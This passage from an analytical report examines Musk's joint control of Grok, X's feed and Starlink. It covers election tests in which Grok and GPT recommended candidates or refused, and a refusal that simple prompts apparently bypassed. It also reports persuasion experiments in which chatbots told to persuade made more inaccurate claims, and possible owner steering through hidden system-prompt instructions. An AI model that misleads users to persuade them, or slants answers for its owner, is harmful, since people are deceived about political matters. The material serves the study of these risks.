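When Convovo switched off web search in a smaller test of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, chose a Republican once and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat three times. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, whereas Grok's came mainly from what it searched for and found. A larger test supports this up to a point. With search off and the candidates listed by name and party, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. But Convovo had changed both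 the search setting and the way the candidates were listed, so the party labels may have caused some of the refusals. Grok also writes its own search terms, and it could have learned in training to look for conservative sources.

Convovo could not rule out hidden instructions either. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of words) that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. These might be only a technical description of the search tool, or they might contain instructions about which sources to prefer.

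Few voters would ask the question the way Convovo did. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer it, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts bypassed the refusals and produced similar recommendations. But people who work around a refusal have already decided they want a recommendation, and they may be unusual in other ways.

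A more natural question gave a different result. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days up to the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok drew on The New York Times more than on any other news outlet. Convovo ran its test during the same weeks, so the pressure to choose a candidate may have changed which sources Grok used. The results also depend on the timing, or perhaps on the version of Grok. A year earlier, a writer for the conservative website PJ Media gave Grok some sample ballots and reported the result under the headline *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025).

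The Washington Post had tested models on policies instead of candidates in June 2026, and found that most of them, including Grok, leaned left. Schaul put more than two dozen political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy, to the models behind six chatbots, with a limit of 30 words per answer. He marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's model gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

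Google's model fit a second point of view into thirty words, though that limit leaves little room for one. Anthropic complained that its model, Claude, normally has more space for context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, but Schaul had asked each question five more times and found the leanings fairly stable.

### What would count as evidence of steering

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", but OpenAI's model leaned left in both tests. Gab, a right-wing social network, says that it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet in Schaul's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A company can thus have a slanted model without steering it, or try to steer a model and fail. A model's slant is therefore poor evidence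 of what its owner intended, though it may still affect users.

An instruction, an internal message or a rating guide would be much better evidence, and the February 2025 prompt is the obvious example. Outsiders seldom see such documents, but they can put a fixed set of questions to a model every week and look for sudden changes, using rival models as a comparison. Suppose that right-leaning answers from Grok rose from 20% to 45% after an update, while those from its rivals rose from 20% to 25%. Events in the news might explain 5 points of Grok's rise. The other 20 would probably come from something Grok's owner had done, though perhaps not on purpose.

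Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. A change over time suggests steering more strongly than a single score would, but xAI also replaced its models often, and new training can change a model's politics unintentionally. Musk's promise to fix Grok's answer on Western civilisation is stronger evidence because the complaint came first and the change he wanted followed within a day.

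Researchers could also test whether a model favours its owner. A general left or right lean could come from the internet text it was trained on, but that is a less likely explanation if the model rates one businessman above everyone else, or goes easy on X while criticising Facebook for the same thing. Researchers could ask identical questions about Musk and other founders, or about Starlink and its competitors. Neither the Post nor Convovo did this, and it would reveal more about the risks of joint ownership than more questions about taxes. Governments that demand neutral models, as Trump did in an executive order, face the same problem, because a model could score as neutral on public policy and still favour its owner.

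### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Many X users check a post by replying "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers in public, usually within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Their own 10% sample of requests containing a few common phrases in January and February 2026 had 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day for those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, puts the total at tens of thousands a day.

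*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the source of the 2025 count, also compared Grok with three professional fact-checkers. In the newer version of the results, which covers 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. An earlier version, based on 100 posts, found a wider gap, 54.5% against 64.0%. It also found that versions of Grok available through the API did better than the bot answering people on X. Grok seems to be about as good as a professional on a typical post, although the low agreement among the professionals makes this an easy standard to meet.

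Grok's fact-checks are less accurate on some days than its average suggests. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during a flood of fake and recycled war footage in June 2025. Mantzarlis reports that Grok confidently spread falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran, and that X's own head of product has had to correct it. He still thinks its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts. But people most want a check in the first hour after an event, when reliable reports are scarce and Grok has little to rely on except other posts.

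The evidence doesn't suggest that xAI had made Grok's verdicts partisan. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, yet *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Wack and Warren found that Grok called 51.4% of the questioned posts true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. They also had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts. Where that model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

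Grok's answers have also contradicted its owner. In March 2025 it replied to a user that it had labelled Musk a top spreader of misinformation on X, and that xAI had tried to adjust its answers about this. The reply is weak evidence of any such adjustment, because a model's account of what its makers have done to it is unreliable. In June 2025 Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting the legacy media and said he was working on it. When Mantzarlis examined Grok's replies in March 2026, they still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged.

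These contradictions show that Musk's control over Grok's answers is incomplete, at least at the level of individual posts. They are weaker evidence of what he could do if he tried harder or cared less about the quality of the product. Users would also find it hard to see where a slanted verdict came from. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

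X also corrects posts through Community Notes, a system in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The company sets the rules, but it would have trouble dictating what a particular note says. Only 3.3% of the top-level posts that Wack and Warren studied carried a displayed note, and Grok gave about 30 answers for every post that did. However, Wack and Warren cite research by Bobek and colleagues showing that Grok's replies often reach small audiences.

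People may be using Community Notes less because of Grok. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes work by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok arrived on X with a projection of the earlier trend. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have caused part of the decline, and Renault and his co-authors, who saw a similar drop in proposed notes, say their data do not establish a cause. If users are replacing one system with the other, fact-checking on X is moving from a crowd that Musk cannot easily direct to a model whose instructions his company can rewrite in minutes.

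## Experiments on how far chatbots and feeds change opinions

An owner who slants a model's answers gains epistemic power only if those answers change what people believe. In experiments, chatbots told to argue for a position have often shifted opinions by about ten points in 15 minutes or less, though most of the shift fades within months. X's feed has produced smaller changes over several weeks, and neither effect translates directly into votes.

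### Chatbots against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how persuasive AI models and people are. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several leading models, including Grok 4.20. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

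The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for the human side. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
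| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

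Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers went back to 2,782 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had vanished after four and a half months.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The leading commercial models shifted opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, with Grok 3 near the bottom of that range. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect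 remained after a month.

In the other study, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one side in a real election. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The American experiment involved 2,306 people and took place two months before the 2024 election. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firmer opinions of Trump. Even so, the pro-Harris effect was about four times the effect that researchers had measured for campaign adverts in 2016 and 2020.

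### Why the chatbots were persuasive, and what it cost in accuracy

The chatbots won mainly by producing more claims. In the 2026 experiments, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

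In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Personalising replies using the participant's starting opinion, and in some versions their age, party and other details, added less than one point.

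These experiments suggest that giving Grok access to X's data about its users would make it only slightly more persuasive. A sentence in the system prompt has a larger effect, and any chatbot company can write one, whether or not it owns a social platform.

Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to invent facts made more false claims but persuaded no more people. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model pushed to give more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

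In the 2026 experiments, participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Warnings can make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found this effect from a short general warning in two experiments with 3,208 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit from disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade. However, an owner who secretly steers a model is unlikely to warn its users, so the warning would have to come from a regulator, a school or a competitor.

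### Slant in ordinary answers about an election

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade, but most people who ask about an election get an answer from a model with no such instructions. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, examined the answers people get in their own accounts. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races asked it a set of questions. Each user asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory had been on.

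With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small change of roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The results are preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether anybody's opinion changed.

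A chatbot that shares each user's political preference pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it is more likely to strengthen existing opinions than to change the result of an election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a chatbot that shared their preference supported their candidate slightly more afterwards. An owner's slant would instead push everyone the same way, as Grok's Republican choices and GPT's Democratic ones did in Convovo's test.

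### What X's feed does to opinions

The best evidence on X comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users, who were paid to take part, to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

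Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were

- 4.7 points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

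Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not measurably change. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats showed almost none.

By contrast, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. The researchers accept that people who had gone out of their way to choose a chronological feed may instead have been different to begin with and reacted differently.

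If the first explanation is right, a remedy that only lets users turn the algorithm off will come too late for many of them. In that case, an owner could also change the ranking for a few months, change it back, and still leave users following different accounts.

The algorithm showed people more political posts of every kind, but it favoured conservative ones. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the feed to 17.1%, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), also found that the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts for users of different politics, which suggests a general tilt more than a response to personal taste.

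A feed's slant, like a chatbot's, does not prove that its owner steered it. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a year before Musk endorsed Trump. They also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

Deliberately re-ranking a feed can also change how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study that *Science* published in 2025. They built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of American volunteers during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added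 more of them for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They measured the changes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Although outside researchers were rearranging the feed with a browser extension, three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and X's own engineers could rearrange it more smoothly and for every user.

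### The jump in engagement with Musk's posts

On 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman shot at Donald Trump, Musk endorsed him on X. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, compared Musk's account before and after that date with prominent left-wing and right-wing political accounts. They used more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent.

| | Increase for Musk | Increase for the other accounts |
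|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

If Musk's view counts had grown only as fast as everyone else's, his posts would have had about a third fewer views after July. This comparison accounts for the general rise in interest during an election summer, but not for any interest specific to Musk. He had just become the most famous new supporter of a candidate who had nearly been killed, so more people may have wanted to read his posts.

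Even if the algorithm did boost Musk's posts, that would not have required a decision by anyone at X. X ranks posts partly by how likely users are to react to them. When more people began to like and repost Musk's posts, the existing system would probably have shown them to more people, which would have brought in more likes. Graham and Andrejevic say that outsiders cannot be sure of the cause, and that X has restricted researchers' access to data since Musk took over. Settling the question would require the company's record of changes made to the ranking code that July, or the scores the system gave to comparable posts before and after.

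There is better evidence for an earlier episode. In 2023, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts after his Super Bowl post did worse than a similar one by President Biden, and he seemed to confirm this with a joke picture. This makes a similar boost in 2024 more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### What X has published about its ranking system

Musk promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts X recommends and to update it every month, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. X (2026) describes the system in the notes to a May version of the code. It collects recent posts from accounts a user follows, adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has reacted to before, and removes duplicates, blocked accounts and the like. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post.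 These include liking it, replying to it, reposting it and reporting it. The score is

*score = sum of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)*

with further adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed. Actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights.

X's notes don't include the values of the weights, which can reverse the order of two posts. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of liking a photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative claim and a 3% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as it did in documents from the company's first code release in 2023, the provocative claim ranks higher, with 0.85 against 0.37.

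The other large gap is the full trained model. X supplies only a "mini" version, which lets outsiders run the program but not reproduce anyone's real feed. The model is "Grok-based" in that X adapted the code of Grok-1, an early Grok model, to predict what users will do. The notes do not show that the Grok chatbot also scores posts, so a new line in the chatbot's system prompt would not necessarily affect the ranking.

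An earlier release tied Grok and the feed more closely. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X published in 2025 backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on something X had left out. All 30 weights were set to a placeholder value of zero. The code could remove posts based on Grok labels such as "spam" and use others, such as "low quality", in ranking, but it included neither Grok's instructions nor definitions of the labels. This part was switched off in the published settings, and outsiders cannot tell whether X had switched it on for the live feed.

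One Grok label marked a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label had no effect on recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the code could also record how many left-wing and right-wing posts each user saw, and the release does not show who would use those records.

X has been more open than its competitors in publishing this much, but favouritism has become harder for outsiders to find in the code. The 2023 code explicitly multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by two or four. In the 2025 code that boost no longer ran, but whether an author paid for verification was still an input to a model that X kept private. X now says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". If the current model favoured Musk or a political party, the code might contain no explicit rule for it.

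### From the laboratory to an election

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The chatbot experiments mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers paid people to receive the messages. Few voters will choose to spend 14 minutes on dense arguments about housing policy. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary campaigning was still much easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

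Unlike a chatbot's arguments, those in a feed are short and scattered, but people receive them without asking. Three-quarters of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. Common ownership could help a persuader in one way here, because X can put a Grok button or a Grok reply in front of people who would never have opened a chatbot to discuss politics.

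People also choose their sources. If conservatives ask Grok and liberals ask ChatGPT, each model's users will mostly be people who already agree with its answers. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI had a larger advantage with participants who began by disagreeing, but those are the people least likely to seek out a model they think is biased.

One objection to the chatbot experiments is that participants hear one persuader and answer the survey straight away, whereas voters hear opponents, friends and news reports for months. This objection is weaker against the feed experiments, because their participants went on with their normal lives and still changed some of their opinions.

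Fading matters most when the persuasion happens long before the vote. On the figures above, a conversation a month before the election would keep about two-fifths of its effect, and one in the previous winter perhaps a seventh. Repeated conversations could renew the effect, but researchers have yet to test this. That is probably the most important gap in the research for anyone worried about a chatbot that people use every day.

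Finally, changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led people to act, and filling conversations with information was less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions.

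### An upper bound on the votes a chatbot could move

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose that the owner of one chatbot wants to help one candidate in a two-candidate race, and make every assumption generous to the owner:

- **Reach.** Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Assume that voters are like other adults and that all of these people use this owner's chatbot.
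- **Attention.** Every one of them has a full persuasive conversation just before voting, so nothing fades.
- **Opponents.** Half of them start out on the other side. The rest already support the owner's candidate.
- **Effect.** The conversation works as well as those in Canada and Poland, and a 10-point shift means that 10% of opponents switch their votes.
- **Competition.** Nobody else persuades them back, and there is only one conversation each.

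The share of all votes that switch is then reach × ½ × 10%. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice that share.

| Case | Voters reached | Votes switched | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher survey figure | 40% | 2% | 4 points |
| Lower survey figure | 8% | 0.4% | 0.8 points |
| Lower figure, but only a quarter use this chatbot | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2 points |
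| The same, with the 1.5-point effect on likely Harris voters | 2% | 0.015% | 0.03 points |

In a state with five million voters, the second row means 20,000 switched votes, enough to overturn a lead of just under 40,000, and the last row means 750. I think the last two rows are much closer to what Grok could do in an American election today, and even they assume that every user has a full conversation in which Grok tries to persuade them.

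The bound holds only if its assumptions do. The most persuasive model in the *Science* study moved opponents by 25 points, but that was on policies, where people may be more flexible than they are about candidates. An effect of that size would multiply every figure in the first three rows by two and a half. Frequent conversations could raise the figures further, and so could people who repeat what the chatbot told them.

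### A slanted model and a slanted feed together

None of these experiments combined a slanted model with a slanted feed, so they do not test the worry that the two reinforce each other through false confirmation.

An experiment with four groups could test how the effects of a slanted model and a slanted feed combine. One group would have a neutral model and a neutral feed, one would have only the model slanted, one only the feed, and one both. Suppose the slanted model alone moved opinions by 4 points and the slanted feed alone by 3. If both together moved them by 7, the effects would add up. A result of 9 would mean that each made the other more convincing, and a result of 5 would mean that they were largely persuading the same people of the same things.

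Even a result of 9 would not by itself be an argument against joint ownership, since two separate owners with the same politics could produce it. The researchers would also have to tell some participants that the model and the feed had the same owner. If the result for those participants fell back to 7, people had been mistaking the model and the feed for independent sources.

Most of the tools for such an experiment already exist. Piccardi and colleagues rearranged X feeds without the company's help, and anyone can give a chatbot slanted instructions through a developer interface. The main obstacle is the number of participants. Measuring the extra 2 points takes about four times as many people as measuring one effect equally precisely in a simple two-group experiment.

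## Starlink in Brazil and Ukraine

Chatbots and feeds can influence only people who are online, and in some places a satellite company decides who can get online. Two long disputes have tested Starlink's power over access. In Brazil in 2024, Musk's control of both Starlink and X changed the outcome, mostly to his disadvantage. In Ukraine, limits on Starlink service disrupted drone missions in October 2026, but a satellite company with no chatbot or social platform could have caused the same disruption.

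### How an operator can limit service

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that sends a user's data to a passing satellite, which relays it to a ground station connected to the rest of the internet. Many of the satellites can also pass data to each other by laser, so the ground station may be in another country. The operator can limit service in four ways:

- **Place.** The network knows where each terminal is and can refuse service inside any area the operator draws on a map.
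- **Terminal.** Each dish has its own identifier, linked to an account. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.
- **Speed.** The network can drop a terminal that moves faster than a set limit. A low limit disables a drone but leaves a dish on a roof working normally.
- **Destination.** The operator can refuse to look up a website's address, or discard traffic on its way to the site's servers. Encryption does not prevent this, because the network has to know where to send the data.

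An operator can single out particular content only by blocking traffic to specific destinations, and users can often get round such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the destination from the operator.

Governments have some control over satellite operators too. They license the service and its radio frequencies, and they have legal power over any ground stations, staff and bank accounts inside their borders.

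### Brazil, August to October 2024

The dispute began when Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Many belonged to supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Musk called the orders censorship, X defied some of them, and Moraes imposed fines. On 17 August 2024 X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, which left the court with no local representative and little hope of collecting the fines.

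Moraes then froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts, which the company disclosed on 29 August. He reasoned that X and Starlink belonged to a single economic group under Musk. Starlink objected that it was being held responsible for another company's fines without a hearing. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X nationwide and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach it.

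Other large providers blocked X, but Starlink told Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, on 1 September that it would not do so until the court unfroze its money. Anatel could have revoked Starlink's licence, which would also have put the company's 23 Brazilian ground stations at risk. On 3 September Starlink said it would block X while it continued to fight the freeze in court.

Ten days later the court took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) to cover X's fines and unfroze the bank accounts. About 11 million reais came from Starlink and the rest from X. X then named a legal representative, blocked the user accounts in question and paid further fines, and Moraes allowed it to return on 8 October.

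Starlink's refusal was an attempt at cross-layer leverage, since it used control of the network to bargain with a court in a dispute about the platform. But the network gave X little protection. Starlink had about 250,000 customers in Brazil, where X had more than 20 million users. Even if every Starlink connection had served three people who used X, the refusal would have kept the platform open for less than 4% of X's Brazilian users. The refusal lasted only a few days, and Starlink asked for the release of its own money rather than the return of X.

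The court's leverage was much stronger. It collected most of that payment from Starlink, which it could hardly have done if X and Starlink had had unrelated owners. X had closed its office to try to escape the court's reach, but the court could still enforce its orders against Starlink's assets. Joint ownership therefore gave the state and the owner power over each other.

That might reassure people who worry about Musk, but a government could use the same method to silence its critics. The method has also become easier to justify since the mergers, because SpaceX's other shareholders can no longer complain that they are paying for another company's conduct. However, a court may still have to deal with separate subsidiaries.

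SpaceX could have put far more pressure on Brazil by threatening to disconnect its customers there, many of whom live in parts of the Amazon with few alternatives. There is no evidence that it made this threat. Musk offered to keep Brazilians connected for free while Starlink's accounts were frozen. A country whose army depended on Starlink would have been in a weaker position than Brazil.

### Ukraine before October 2026

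Ukraine uses two SpaceX services, and reports of disruptions often confuse them. Starlink is the commercial service. Starshield is a military version that SpaceX provides to the US government, with terminals that are hard to jam. Both names appear in reports of the same disruptions, and it is often unclear which service a particular drone was using.

Musk switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022 after an appeal from Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs. Later that year, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but the drones had no Starlink connection near the coast. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage turned off. Isaacson then corrected this, writing that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it.

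The second dispute concerns Ukraine's counteroffensive around Kherson that autumn. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during the advance, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Kherson was the more serious case, because troops had planned around a service that already worked.

In March 2025 Musk promised never to disconnect Ukraine, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. In early 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by restricting terminals that Russian forces had installed on attack drones without authorisation. The Ukrainian government welcomed the restrictions, which showed how precisely SpaceX could control service at the front.

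### The speed limits of October 2026

Overnight on 14 October, terminals on Ukrainian drones and vehicles began to lose their connections when they moved too fast. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist who advises Zelensky, reported that terminals with Starshield's "military package" now worked only at speeds up to 100 mph (161 km/h). According to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), he said the armed forces had received no warning and the change had disrupted several missions.

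Some drones lost their connection at lower speeds than the limit implied. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, fighting near Huliaipole in the south, reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h. In that time a drone flies about 300 to 670 metres without its pilot. Crews could slow down to keep the link, but slower drones are easier to shoot down. Medium-range strike drones need high speed to take off, and at least one unit cancelled missions. Beskrestnov also warned that Ukraine might lose one of its few good defences against Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones, because the drones that intercept them rely on Starlink.

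Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, publicly asked for the limit to be lifted. Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on it. Trump administration officials contradicted him, telling Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had not ordered the restrictions. That evening Ukraine's defence ministry said that connections had improved at speeds up to 160 km/h, but that the limit remained.

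**15 to 18 October.** A source in the ministry told The Record on 15 October that Starshield was working again on terminals in motion. In an interview that week, Zelensky blamed both SpaceX and the United States and said he felt betrayed by Trump. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported on 16 October that SpaceX had acted at the White House's request. UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026) reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called such reports false and said that Ukraine had asked for Starshield so that it could strike deep inside Russia, but did not have access to it.

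By 23 October, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal had published conflicting reports about where the order had come from. Reuters attributed the Starshield limit to somebody inside the White House, while the Journal attributed the slowdown to Musk. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Asked Musk to Lift Ukraine Starlink Restrictions, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal also reported that Trump had asked Musk to lift the restrictions and that service improved afterwards. Trump said on 23 October that he had not spoken to Musk about the problem.

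**24 October.** Zelensky announced that speeds were back where they needed to be. Defence minister Yevhenii Khmara said the ministry had recorded stable connections above 250 miles per hour (about 400 km/h), according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*.

Musk then gave a different explanation, writing that the Ukrainian military had broken Starlink's terms by using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" the week before. *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that Musk still held the US government responsible for any change to Starshield. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) contrasted the new explanation, "We simply enforced our terms", with the ten days in which Musk had blamed Washington.

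On 25 October, Ukrainian officials denied that the military had broken Starlink's terms, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). The terms are less clear than Musk suggested. He said that Starlink was for "civilian or defensive use", which would seem to allow drones that shoot down other drones. But Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026) quotes Starlink's website as saying that the service is not "designed or intended" for offensive or defensive weapons. That wording makes interceptor drones no more acceptable than strike drones. It also reads as much like a disclaimer as a ban. SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine was putting terminals on drones.

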